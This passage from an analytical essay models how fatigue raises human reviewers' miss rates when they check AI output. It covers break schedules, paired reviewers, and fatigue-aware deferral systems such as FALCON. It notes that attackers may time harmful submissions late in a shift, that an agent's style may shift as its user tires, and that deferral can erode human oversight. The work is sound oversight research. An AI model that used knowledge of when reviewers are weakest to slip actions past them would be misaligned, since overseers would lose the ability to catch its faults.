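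The injury data are a poor guide to how much the estimated miss rate should rise late in a long shift, because they don't measure missed faults. As a second invented example, suppose the odds of a miss are 25 percent higher from the ninth hour to the twelfth. With 60-minute blocks and full recovery from breaks, the reviewer misses 13.3 percent of faults in the first eight hours and 16.1 percent in the last four. The average for the whole shift is 14.3 percent, which understates the miss rate in the last four hours.

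Folkard and Lombardi's model implies that extra breaks could make up for the longer shift. Under the model, five 12-hour shifts with a break every two hours are safer than six 10-hour shifts with a break every four. In the invented example, switching to 30-minute blocks for the last four hours would cut the miss rate in those hours to 12.7 percent, below the rate earlier in the day.

Both calculations assume that a break restores as much late in a long shift as early on, but there is some reason to doubt this. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) draws on a study of trainee radiologists whose performance fell during each working day and partly recovered after a midday break, but recovered less towards the end of the week. A cautious analyst could use a weaker recovery rule after the eighth hour. The duty factor should return to 1 only after enough sleep.

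A team that works at night needs a separate curve for those hours, since the NORAD operators' performance declined with time on task only on the midnight shift.

### When faults arrive late

The average is the right figure if faults are spread evenly through the work, but often they won't be. An update may introduce an error into every output from four o'clock onwards, or an attacker may choose when to submit something harmful. In a long agent task, mistakes may build on each other, so someone who reads the log in order reaches the worst part last.

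For this reason the team should also report the miss rate in the worst part of the schedule. In the hypothetical 60-minute block, the miss rate averages 13.3 percent overall but nearly 19 percent in the last ten minutes. With 30-minute blocks and full recovery, the last ten minutes average 11.3 percent. The two schedules therefore differ by 7.5 points in their last ten minutes, compared with 2.9 points overall. A team that watches for rare actions it can't undo should probably choose its schedule by the miss rate in the worst ten minutes.

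The agent's outputs may also change as the reviewer tires. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether an agent's style shifts when its user shows signs of fatigue, for example towards longer or more confident answers. If it does, late items are harder to judge for a reason separate from the reviewer's own decline, and a reliability curve measured on one mix of outputs will not fit a different mix.

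### Counting the decline twice

The easiest mistake is to apply the decline to a miss rate that already includes it. Suppose a team seeds faults throughout its 60-minute blocks and finds that reviewers miss 13.3 percent. An analyst treats this as the fresh rate and applies the hypothetical curve, which raises misses by a third on average over the hour. The estimate is then 17.8 percent, although the true figure is the 13.3 percent the team measured. The error of 4.4 percentage points is larger than the benefit of moving to 30-minute blocks.

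If the schedule isn't going to change, the measured average needs no correction for time on task. To predict the rate under a different schedule, the analyst first has to work back to the fresh rate, here by dividing 13.3 percent by 1.33 to get 10 percent. The multipliers in HEART and similar methods also apply to a fresh rate, not to an average from past shifts.

The duty factor can also include some of the decline from time on task. If reviewers take fewer breaks in the afternoon, a comparison of morning and afternoon misses will mix the effect of hours on duty with the effect of time since the last break. An analyst who uses the full difference as the duty factor and then adds a curve for time on task will count part of the decline twice. Folkard and Lombardi had a similar problem with night shifts, because their estimate of night risk came from studies of people who had usually worked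 several nights in a row. The estimate already included some of the increase in risk over successive nights, so they worked back to the risk on the first night before adding that increase.

### Two reviewers who tire together

Many teams have two people check the same item. Multiplying their miss rates gives the share of faults that both miss only if their misses are independent. If each misses 15 percent on average, the product is 2.25 percent, but fatigue can make them more likely to miss the same faults, which would make the true share higher.

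Suppose each of two reviewers misses 10 percent of faults in the first half of a session and 20 percent in the second, and that their errors are otherwise independent. If they read the items in the same order, both miss 1 percent of faults in the first half (0.10 × 0.10) and 4 percent in the second (0.20 × 0.20), which averages 2.5 percent. If they read in opposite orders, every item is read by one reviewer in the first half of a session and by the other in the second half, so both miss 2 percent of faults (0.10 × 0.20).

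The general rule comes from software testing. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, showed that two checks together miss more than the product of their miss rates whenever the faults that are hard for one tend to be hard for the other. The difference is the covariance of the two miss probabilities across faults:

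both miss = (average for A × average for B) + covariance

In the example, reading in the same order gives a covariance of +0.25 percentage points, and reading in opposite orders gives −0.25.

Differences between faults can matter more than reading order. Suppose, ignoring fatigue, that half of the faults are easy and half are hard, and that each reviewer misses 5 percent of the easy ones and 25 percent of the hard ones. Each reviewer still misses 15 percent on average, but both miss 3.25 percent of all faults, compared with the 2.25 percent given by multiplying their average miss rates. That one-point increase is twice the difference that reading order made. Littlewood and colleagues prove that applying the same method twice can never do better than this simple product, and does worse whenever some faults are harder to find than others.

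Two reviewers who use different methods, though, can miss fewer faults together than the product of their overall miss rates predicts. If one checks claims against sources and the other checks the reasoning, each may catch what the other tends to miss. Suppose one misses 5 percent of factual faults and 25 percent of faults in reasoning, the other has the opposite rates, and the two kinds of fault are equally common. Both then miss 1.25 percent of faults, compared with the 2.25 percent that the product predicts. Littlewood and colleagues warn that such a result may be hard to achieve when separate teams write different versions of a program, but they think it more plausible for methods of finding faults. For a review team, giving two people different instructions looks more promising than reversing the queue.

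Reversing the queue for one of two reviewers takes almost no extra effort when both work through a finished batch. It won't help if reviewers' performance hardly declines. In the English mammography trial, it made no difference to the number of cancers detected (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016, *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*). When items must be reviewed as they arrive, the two reviewers can stagger their breaks instead, so that they don't both reach the end of a block at the same time.

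### FALCON: sending work elsewhere as people tire

An alternative to scheduling breaks in advance is to track how much work someone has done and change what they receive accordingly. In machine learning, "learning to defer" means training a system to decide which cases to handle itself and which to pass to a person. Most such systems treat the person as equally reliable all day. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) describes FALCON, which assumes that accuracy depends on how many cases the person has already judged.

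Its fatigue curve has two phases. Accuracy first rises during a short warm-up, slowly and then faster, until it reaches a peak. After that it follows an S-shaped decline:

accuracy = floor + (peak − floor) / (1 + e^(k × (cases − midpoint)))

The decline is gradual at first, steepest at the midpoint, and then levels off near the floor. The constant k sets how sudden the decline is. In one of the paper's examples, applied to a session of 100 cases, the person starts at 90 percent accuracy and reaches 100 percent after five cases. Accuracy then falls to 85 percent after about 37 cases and 73 percent after 60, and ends close to the 70 percent floor.

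Each case sent to the person makes them slightly less accurate on later ones, so FALCON has to plan ahead. For example, it may handle a moderately hard case itself to save the person for a harder one. It learns to plan this way by trial and error over many simulated sessions, within limits on the share of cases it can send to the person.

Zhang and colleagues compared FALCON with four other systems on images of everyday objects, colon tissue, mouse bone and scenes that evoke emotions. They averaged each system's accuracy over every division of work, from all human to all AI. FALCON beat the best rival by 0.9 to 3.0 points. When all the systems had trained on the same kind of person, its advantage was 0.8 points with someone who hardly tired and 5.0 points with someone who tired very fast.

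These results show that planning for fatigue helps if people tire in the way the model assumes. The tests used only simulated people, so they can't show whether real people tire that way. The simulated people also made errors at random, so they were no more likely to get a hard case wrong than an easy one. FALCON had an advantage because the rival systems were built for people whose accuracy doesn't change, and in this test it did.

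The check against clinical data offers limited support because it was also a simulation. Zhang and colleagues took a published curve from 1997, in which radiologists' rate of correct recalls fell from 78 to 66 percent over 100 mammograms, and applied it to simulated experts judging colon tissue. FALCON again did best. The curve fell within the range they had already simulated, so the range isn't unreasonable, but no radiologist worked with the system. The curve also had no warm-up phase. Its 12-point fall is much larger than the fall in the Norwegian screening records, where the share of cancers detected dropped by less than two points between the 10th case and the 100th.

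FALCON's main limitation for planning breaks is that it allows no recovery within a session. Accuracy resets between sessions, which represents a night's rest. Cases that the AI handles neither tire nor refresh the person, so someone who waits an hour for the next case returns exactly as tired as before. Zhang and colleagues made this assumption to keep the problem simple. As a result, FALCON can help decide how to allocate a person's limited attention, but not when they should stop.

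Mou and colleagues tried to avoid assuming a particular curve by using a system that adjusts to whether the person got recent cases right. In an image-labelling dataset, they found nine people who had passed its attention checks but whose accuracy fell by more than 10 points between the two halves of their session. Any selection of the largest drops in a dataset will include some that happened by chance, but the example shows that an average can hide people who decline a lot.

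The new system was 0.9 to 3.3 points more accurate than a standard one with simulated people who followed the curves of three real labellers. Replaying the labellers' actual answers gave similar gains, although the gain for one of the three could have been due to chance. Removing all information about recent answers lowered accuracy by at most 0.36 points when the person followed the same curve as in training. Most of the benefit therefore came from having learned that person's usual pattern in advance, so a team without such a record can't expect the same gains.

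Both systems hand cases to the AI when the person gets tired, but a team that checks AI output can't hand the check back to the system it is checking. Mou and colleagues acknowledge that their approach can reduce human oversight if the model is wrong. They suggest extending it to several experts and sending each case to whoever is most reliable at the time, which would suit a review team better. They also point out that once a system stops sending someone cases, it can't detect that they have recovered.

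### Choosing a curve without local data

A team that hasn't measured its own decline should calculate the result under several curves and see whether its decision changes. A flat curve is a sensible lower end. The Norwegian readers' misses rose by a third over about an hour and a half, which gives a mild curve. The hypothetical curve, in which misses double within an hour, is a reasonable steep one, since busy airport screeners' misses more than doubled within 30 minutes.

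Suppose a team that works in 60-minute blocks is considering 30-minute blocks. With the shorter blocks, reviewing the same number of items at the same pace would take 14 percent more staff time. The team could instead keep the 60-minute blocks and use that extra time to give one item in seven, chosen at random, a second independent review. The table compares the two options, assuming that reviewers miss 10 percent of the time when fresh and recover fully during breaks, except where noted.

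| Assumed curve | Fewer misses with 30-minute blocks | Fewer misses with second reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0 points | 1.3 points |
| Mild | 0.6 points | 1.4 points |
| Steep | 2.9 points | 1.7 points |
| Steep, but breaks restore nothing | 0 points | 2.3 points |

The second reviews help under every assumption, while shorter blocks do better only if reviewers' performance declines steeply and breaks restore it. Faults that are hard for everyone would somewhat reduce the gain from second reviews, and choosing the riskiest items for them instead of random ones would probably increase it. A team that doesn't know which row describes it should start with the second reviews. If it has good reason to think its work resembles busy baggage screening, shorter blocks may be a better use of the time.

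The range should cover different recovery rules as well as different decline curves, and the team should say which combination it used. The invented example supports an estimate of "10 to 20 percent, depending on the decline and on how well breaks work," though a single figure such as 13.3 percent would be more satisfying. The team needs a more exact figure only if its decision would differ between the two ends of the range, in which case it can next measure the decline and how well breaks work.

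Until a team has measured a reduction in misses from breaks in its own work, its safety case should use the same estimated miss rate with breaks as without them. Laboratory observers recovered after a rest, but professional screeners showed no benefit in an hour-long test, and nobody has run the experiment with people who review AI output. The team can still schedule breaks, because long sessions without them left screeners more distressed.
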